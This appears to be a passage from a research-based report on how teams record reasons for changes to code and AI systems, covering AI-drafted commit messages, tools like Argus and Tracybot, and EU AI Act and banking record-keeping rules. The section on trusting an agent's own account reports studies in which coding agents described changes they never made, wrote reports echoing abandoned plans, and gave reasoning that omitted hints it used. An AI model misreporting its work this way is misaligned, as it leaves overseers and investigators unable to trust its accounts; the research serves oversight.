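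An AI system might draft a reason from the change itself, extract one from discussions and tickets, or keep the conversation in which the change took shape. When an agent makes the change, it and a developer often decide much of it in conversation, which software can easily save.

### Drafting a reason from the change

The simplest method is to give a language model the old and new code and ask for a commit message. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, showed models a few past changes with their messages, followed by the change to describe. For one set of projects, three volunteers gave the messages from GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, an average of 4.08 for informativeness, compared with 3.55 for the developers' own.

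An informative message can still give a reason that nobody had. In one example, a developer replaced a link in the Czech version of a program with a link to a Czech page and wrote only "Update urls.js" as the message. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that the change fixed a wrong link. The researchers consider this the better message, and it describes the edit better. But the code doesn't show that the old link was wrong, since the Czech page may have just gone live.

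A better model can't fully recover the reason for a change, because the reason isn't in the code. A model given only the drop in a refund threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 might write "reduce unnecessary manual reviews", even if the team had lowered the number to suit a new model's scores.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation*, acknowledge that a change alone cannot fully reveal a developer's intent. Their program, TraceMsg, links commits to the problem reports that prompted them:

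1. A model summarises what each commit changed and infers the likeliest reason.
2. A second agent compares these messages with a problem report and ranks the commits that might have fixed it.
3. A third agent comments on the best candidates, and the model rewrites their reasons to take account of the report.
4. The second agent ranks the candidates again.

Across six open-source projects, TraceMsg ranked the right commit first for an average of 89% of the reports. This could help an investigator find the problem an old change was meant to solve. For example, one commit in the Apache Isis project updated a software library. A model's message for the commit correctly gave both version numbers, but only the linked report explained that the program had been leaking memory.

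However, the score measures how well TraceMsg finds commits, not whether its reasons are true. TraceMsg can give the same commit a different reason for each report. Zhou and colleagues sensibly use the rewritten reasons only for ranking and keep the original message. If an investigator gave such a tool a description of a failure, it could fit the reason to the failure, much as hindsight can distort an engineer's memory.

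An AI-drafted reason is safest when the engineer treats it as a guess and corrects it while making the change. Fixing a wrong sentence is usually quicker than writing a new one, but a busy engineer may approve the draft without reading it.

### Extracting reasons from discussions and tickets

Models do better when someone has already written the reason down. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, a 2026 study, found that people rated the commit messages a model drafted as clearer when the model also received the text of the related issue.

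Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, studied where developers record their reasons for changing code. They read the material linked to 63 commits in five Java projects. Developers had recorded a goal for 61 of the commits, a need (the problem that made the change necessary) for 34, and an alternative they did not use for nine. They gave the need in only ten commit messages. In one message from OkHttp, a networking library, the developers said they were dropping support for a protocol feature, but they explained the reason, an Android bug that could crash apps, in the code's documentation and two issues.

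The researchers then built Argus, a program that gathers the linked issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments. A model labels each sentence three times, and Argus keeps the labels it gave at least twice. The model then summarises the goal, need and alternatives. Sun and colleagues tested Argus on 50 of the commits.

| Kind of reason | Recorded sentences that Argus found | Sentences it labelled correctly, out of those it labelled | Cases where it gave a reason but none was recorded |
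|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 95.5% | 76.6% | 2 of 50 |
| Need | 91.1% | 39.2% | 9 of 33 |
| Alternatives | 80.0% | 15.4% | 9 of 14 |

Argus seldom misses a recorded reason, but it often reports one that isn't there. Many errors came from treating a problem mentioned in the discussion as the reason for the change. In the OkHttp discussion, Argus also listed a workaround as a possible alternative, although a later commenter said the app already used it.

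A more capable model did better only when given instructions tailored to it. The researchers had developed their instructions for the small model o4-mini, which wrongly labelled 155 sentences. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled 224, possibly because it read reasons into background information. Instructions tailored to GPT-5.2 reduced its errors to 146.

Twelve Java programmers rated the summaries, and in 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that a summary had helped them understand the reason for a change. But the researchers showed them only the code, the original message and the summary, so they couldn't check the summary against the discussions.

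Paixão and colleagues used stronger safeguards in their study of coding agents' instructions. After an agent running on Gemini 4 Argon traced a change to its commits, ordinary software checked that the commits fell between the right releases. A model then had to quote every reason it reported, and software checked the quotations against the source. The model could also answer that there was no reason. Its answers closely matched those of people who checked a sample by hand.

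These safeguards make it harder for a model to invent a reason, but they can't recover one that nobody wrote down.

### Saving the conversation with an agent

A developer has to tell an agent what to do and often explains why. Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, describe a tool that saves this explanation without asking the developer to write anything extra:

1. A plug-in records the developer's prompts and the agent's replies.
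2. When the agent edits the code, Tracybot groups the prompt that led to the edit with the earlier prompts that planned it.
3. It saves a hidden copy of the files, so it can later distinguish the agent's edits from the developer's.
4. When the developer commits the change, Tracybot links the commit to the conversation.
5. A colleague can later click on a line the agent wrote and read the conversation behind it, as well as earlier conversations about the same line.

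The grouping matters because the final prompt may be only "go ahead". PromptTrace, a similar tool, links each line to a single prompt, so it would show only those words. Git AI and Cursor Blame link each line to the whole session but show a summary, which may omit the options the developer considered.

*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, a 2026 paper, uses an invented example to show how a saved conversation could preserve the reason for a change. An agent is setting up automatic retries for messages between two systems. The engineer interrupts to say that retrying at fixed intervals would overwhelm the receiving system as it recovered, so the agent makes the intervals grow and vary. Days later, a colleague asks why, and a search of the conversation finds the engineer's objection, so the engineer didn't need to write a separate record.

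Tracybot can turn a conversation into an architecture decision record. It fills in the date, the prompts, the options and the choice, and marks the record as superseded once none of the agent's lines remain. A person still has to write the parts that take the most thought, which are the reasons for the decision and its consequences.

In a survey by Albu and colleagues, 21 of 24 participants gave Tracybot at least 4 out of 6 for showing a developer's intent clearly. They judged screenshots rather than using the tool, and most had no more than two years' professional experience. No one has yet tested whether saved conversations help people understand a change.

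The tool can also miss the relevant part of a conversation. With Claude Code and Codex, it looks back at no more than five planning prompts in the same session. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 95.5% of the reuse of material between sessions happened more than ten minutes apart. A reason from an earlier session could therefore be hard to connect to the change.

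Transcripts are also long. Those 45 sessions produced 102,233 records, an average of more than 2,000 each. Git AI keeps the whole conversation, while *Lore* proposes short commit messages. A short note is easier to read, but an investigator may need the transcript to check it.

The developers of Aether.jl, a program for simulating plasma and dust, use software that rejects any code change without a journal entry (*Aether.jl*, 2026). The entry names the exact model version, quotes the main prompts and summarises what the agent produced. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes linking full session logs to each commit with a hash.

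Saved conversations, like commit messages, don't record settings that an engineer changes by hand in a control panel. Some participants in Tracybot's survey also worried that companies could use the records to monitor developers. Developers who expect this may give an agent instructions without explaining why.

### How far to trust an agent's own account

Agents already write long accounts of their changes. In the projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for messages written by people. A longer message doesn't necessarily contain a better reason, though, and most research has tested only whether the message matches the code.

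Agents do fairly well on that narrower test. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that their pull request descriptions generally matched the edits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents were slightly better than people at describing individual commits but slightly worse at summarising a whole pull request.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found serious mismatches between the description and the code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The real share may be higher, because their method missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. Of 432 descriptions that at least partly failed to match the code, 45.4% described changes that the agent had not made. An investigator who believed such a description might rule out the real cause,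 but could catch the error by reading the code.

Agents also leave most of their work out of their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports from 5,851 sessions with what the agents had done. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover only about a fifth of the activity log from them. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done, so a report may be least reliable when an investigator most needs to know what changed.

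Checking an agent's reasons is harder because you can't tell from the code whether they are true. Researchers often test a model's stated reasoning with hints. In the version *CRoS* (2026) describes, they choose questions the model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

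A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason disclose more than other models but are still far from reliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models may also keep writing reasons long after settling on an answer. A careful argument in a transcript may therefore have been written after the model made the choice it seems to explain.

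A model's written reasoning is more likely to show how it reached an answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, a 2026 paper, repeated an earlier experiment with eleven models. Some hints gave the answer, while others required a calculation. The earlier finding held across the models, which tended to show the calculation when they needed it to use the hint.

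The same may be true of an agent changing a setting, though this is an extrapolation from experiments that used test questions. If the agent has to analyse 500 past refunds to choose a threshold, its transcript will probably show the analysis. But if it copies a threshold of 0.80 from an old example file, it might write that the change will save reviewers' time and never mention the file.

Asking the agent later may not help, because a model that starts a new session has only the saved text. Even within a session, an agent can lose its earlier reasoning, as Claude Code did because of its caching bug. The agent would then have to infer its reasons from the edits, as an outsider would.

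### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account

A transcript contains more than the agent's explanations. The developer's request records what they wanted, in their own words, before anyone knew the outcome. Test results come from running the code. The log may also record that the agent opened the old example file, even if the agent never mentions the file in its reasoning.

Missing tests are useful evidence too. Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which agents edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of the tasks that agents marked as complete after editing, 57.8% had no proof in the log that the work was done. An investigator could find this problem in the full log, but not in a list of completed tasks.

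A request doesn't always include a reason. "Set the refund threshold to 0.80" is only an instruction, and "go ahead" shows only that somebody agreed. If the agent proposed the change and a developer approved it without comment, there may be no human reason to recover beyond trust in the agent. The transcript can still show what information the developer had at the time, which matters to a reviewer asking why people allowed the change.

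The investigator also has to know that an agent made the change and that a transcript exists. Horikawa and colleagues removed agents' signatures and tried to identify their commits from the content. At least two-thirds of the commits their best detector flagged had no known link to an agent. Recording the agent's involvement at the time is much more reliable than detecting it later.

### Do AI investigators still need written reasons?

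Written reasons would matter less if an AI system could find a faulty change by reading the code. Anthropic tested this after the Claude Code failures by running its review tool on the pull requests behind the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The extra code may have mattered because the bug involved how several parts of Anthropic's software interacted. Anthropic is now adding support for more repositories to its reviews.

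This was a single bug, and Anthropic already knew which pull requests to check, unlike the staff who first looked for the cause. Anthropic does not report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have wrongly flagged, or whether the pull requests stated that the software should delete old reasoning only once. If they did, Opus 4.7 could have compared the code with that stated intention, and its success would partly support keeping such records.

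Amazon's Kiro team uses an AI agent to investigate alarms in a live service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that occurred when a model's replies were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommended next steps. It linked each claim to the query behind it, and an engineer made the final decision.

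The agent relies heavily on what people have written. It can consult 107 guides to particular situations and hundreds of past investigations, and engineers' corrections carry over into later sessions. These records mostly explain how to handle alarms, not why people changed the system, but the agent's use of them suggests that AI investigators can make good documentation more valuable. AI investigators can also repeat mistakes in documentation, and Somarouthu traces one of the agent's errors to this. His report is a company's account of its own product, so it is weak evidence of how well such agents work elsewhere.

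Drawing on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) argues in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is extremely good at examining logs but still struggles to distinguish causation from correlation.

Suppose a team changes its refund agent's model and prompt on the same day, and wrong refunds then increase. The logs show only that the increase followed both changes. An AI investigator could separate the two changes' effects by rerunning past cases, but, like a human reviewer, it would still need a record or an interview to learn why the team accepted the risk.

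AI could therefore reduce both the time it takes to write records and the time they save. In the invented example of a team making 1,000 changes a year, suppose an agent drafts every record and an engineer spends a minute adding anything that never came up in the conversation, such as an accepted risk. The records would take about 17 hours a year instead of 83, so recording every change would be worthwhile if they still saved 48 hours of investigation. But if AI investigators cut the time saved by each useful record from six hours to two, the records would save 16 hours in total, about as much time as they take to write.

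## What do laws and standards require organisations to record?

A team may decide a change record isn't worth even a minute's work unless a law requires one. The broadest relevant law, the EU's AI Act, has detailed requirements for logging what a system does and looser ones for describing how it has changed, but it requires little about why people changed it. An EU rule for financial firms goes further.

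### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act's main recording duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, migration and biometric identification. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that issues refunds or edits code usually would not.

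In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the amending regulation's preamble, technical standards and national preparations were late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

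These duties don't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If a company replaces the model in an older recruitment agent in 2028, it may need a good record of the change to argue that the duties still don't apply.

### What the Act requires

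The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it at work.

| Duty | Where it appears | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Log events | Article 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| Record changes | Article 11 and Annex IV, point 6 | Describe relevant changes the provider has made |
| State reasons | Article 11 and Annex IV, point 2 | Give the rationale for key design choices |
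| Keep records | Articles 18, 19 and 26 | Keep documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months |
| Inform authorities | Articles 18 and 73 | Make documentation available, report serious incidents and cooperate |

The logging duty is the most concrete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, logs must help people spot risks and unplanned major changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could use these logs to learn who confirmed a false match, but the logs don't have to include the person's reasons.

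*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work closely together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. This is one interpretation of Article 12, which doesn't apply yet. Even the fuller logs the paper calls for would mainly record how people use a system, rather than why its developers changed it.

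The gap between logging and explaining is clearest in the documentation rules. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a provider to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", as well as any trade-offs made to meet the Act's technical requirements. For later changes, it requires only "a description of relevant changes", without defining "relevant" or mentioning reasons.

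Suppose a recruitment agent sends an application to a human whenever its confidence is below 0.90, and the provider later lowers this threshold to 0.80. If the threshold counts as a key design choice, the provider has to explain in the original documentation why it was 0.90. To document the change, a single line giving the new number and the date might be enough.

This reading can reasonably be disputed, because Article 11 also requires providers to keep the documentation up to date. A provider that changes a key design choice should arguably update its rationale too, but it could do that by overwriting the old explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* gives the ten-year retention period without specifying whether it covers superseded versions, which an incident investigator is likely to need.

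The ten years also run from the system's launch, not from each change. If a provider changes a threshold in the ninth year, it might have to keep the documentation for only one more year.

Providers have more reason to explain changes they plan in advance. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these "pre-determined" changes, with dated and signed test reports. A major change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment can count as a "substantial modification", which normally requires a new assessment. A provider can avoid the new assessment by deciding early what it expects to change and how it will test the result.

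The Act requires less of small and medium-sized companies, which may use a simplified documentation form that the Commission must create. A small team may record only what the form requires, so assumptions and reasons could go unrecorded if the form has no space for them.

### Changes by customers and model suppliers

Annex IV covers only changes the provider makes. A company that buys a recruitment agent and edits its prompt is usually a deployer, and Article 26 gives deployers no comparable duty to document the edit. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider first.

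If the edit is a substantial modification, the company becomes the provider and takes on the full documentation duties. The original provider must then normally give the company technical documentation and warn it about known limitations and ways the system can fail. The company might learn some of the reasons behind the original design this way.

Many providers also depend on someone else's model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into practical questions. They warn that a company can be responsible for a recruitment system without having the technical information it needs from the model's maker. Such a company could give a good reason for adopting a new model version without knowing why the maker had changed it.

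The Act requires the supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. A careful provider could use this agreement to ask for notice and an explanation of each model update, though the Act doesn't specifically require either.

The minimum period for keeping logs is fairly long compared with current practice. Providers must keep them for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly those on personal data, require otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). A reviewer who starts six weeks after a failure should therefore still find the logs, but they will include the reason for a change only if someone chose to record it.

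### What happens after an incident

The duty to report incidents covers far fewer failures than most teams would want to review. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses and covers only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

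The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread failures and serious disruption of infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Providers must also tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Engineers who want to delete lines from a live prompt to see which one caused the harm would therefore have to notify the authorities first or experiment on a copy.

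Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, earlier than the other duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

Sidhu and colleagues report that the Commission's incident template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and another about the likely cause, and that providers give a definite root cause only in the final report. A provider could answer both questions by naming a faulty threshold, without explaining how its staff came to approve it.

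The AI Office usually enforces the EU's AI Act when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Its officials can inspect offices, copy records, question staff and record their answers. They can also order a company to keep documents. A company that gives misleading information risks a fine.

This could produce a good account of why someone made a change, but only from memory if nobody wrote the reason down, because an order to keep documents can't preserve a note that never existed. The AI Office also uses these powers to check whether a company obeyed the Act, and a company can obey it fully and still make a bad decision about a prompt.

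Two American states have narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. The faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would probably not have triggered any of these reporting duties.

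### General-purpose models

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Like the high-risk rules, they require a model's maker to document the rationale and assumptions behind its key design choices, but don't explicitly require a reason for each later change.

Makers of the most powerful models can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code agree to trace the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. The analysis should cover the model outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. The companies also agree to keep these records for at least five years.

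A company could reasonably include a bad decision to change a safeguard among the contributing factors. But this part of the Code concerns what the company works out after an incident, and it doesn't require staff to record their reasons when they change a safeguard.

### Rules that ask for the purpose of a change

EU regulation 2024/1774, which applies to financial firms, comes closest to requiring a reason for every change. It has applied since January 2025 and covers changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Firms must have procedures for documenting the purpose and scope of a change, its timetable and its expected outcomes. They must also separate the people who approve changes from those who request or carry them out.

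A bank that changes an AI agent's prompt or threshold would presumably have to follow these procedures, even if the agent isn't high-risk. If the engineers stated the expected outcome precisely, a reviewer could compare it with what happened, which would expose a fault like Claude Code's caching bug. The regulation doesn't list rejected alternatives or the team's assumptions among the details firms must document, so a firm could comply without recording that it had tested a threshold on only one model.

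In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to get permission for specific future changes when it seeks approval for the device itself. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance recommending that plans for devices that use AI include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

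For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan would set out the tests the retrained version must pass and the risks if the retraining goes wrong. If the software later missed strokes, investigators would have an account, written before the change, of what the company expected.

This suits a product that changes in ways its maker can foresee. It would be much harder to apply to an agent whose engineers rewrite the prompt every week or whose model supplier makes unannounced updates. Outside investigators may never learn of such updates because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, AI providers have no standard way to disclose evidence to them.

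American banks have a longer history of documenting models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It advised banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, limitations and key assumptions. It also advised them to log all code changes so that auditors could check them.

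Much like the AI Act, the guidance emphasised assumptions when describing a model and traceability when describing changes to its code. But a bank that kept its list of assumptions current could usefully have checked it whenever a model changed. In the refund example, such a list could have prompted the team to retest the threshold when it switched to model B.

### Proposed guidelines and voluntary commitments

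Sidhu and colleagues propose more detailed guidelines for AI systems already in use. They want a complete, time-stamped record of configuration changes, including model updates, further training, safety measures, access to tools and approvals to deploy. They also want organisations to log decisions to recalibrate alert thresholds, and to store all these records so that tampering is detectable. They do not explicitly call for recording the reasons for these changes and decisions.

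Their guideline on organisational changes is to document changes to safeguards, operating procedures and oversight when they occur. Most technical records omit these changes. At Uber, the guideline would have covered the decision to reduce the operators in each test car from two to one. That decision affected how safe the braking design was, but an investigator could not have found it by comparing software versions.

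Sidhu and colleagues also include registers of risk assumptions among the records that can help investigators judge whether an organisation's own choices contributed to an incident. This is the closest they come to asking for a rationale. Their incident report template has no separate field for recent changes, though a reporter could mention them under contributing factors.

They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Many mention some form of logging, including logs of infrastructure changes, but only about half describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The companies may do more than they publish.

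### Do these duties improve investigations?

No known study has tested whether any of these requirements helps investigators explain an incident faster or more accurately. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so they can't provide evidence, and Sidhu and colleagues have not tried their guidelines in an investigation. The medical and banking rules show that regulators can ask for assumptions, tests and expected effects in advance, but not how much these documents help after an incident.

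A legal duty might make some records less informative. Students who had to fill in a "why" box didn't always give a meaningful reason, and a company worried about lawsuits may prefer wording that reveals little. An inspector can easily check that every change has a stated purpose, but would have to investigate to find out whether "improve performance" was the real one.

Europe's banks, which have had to document the purpose of their changes since January 2025, may be the best source of evidence. A researcher could check how often the stated purpose helped to explain the failure in past incidents, but would first need the banks to give access to their records.
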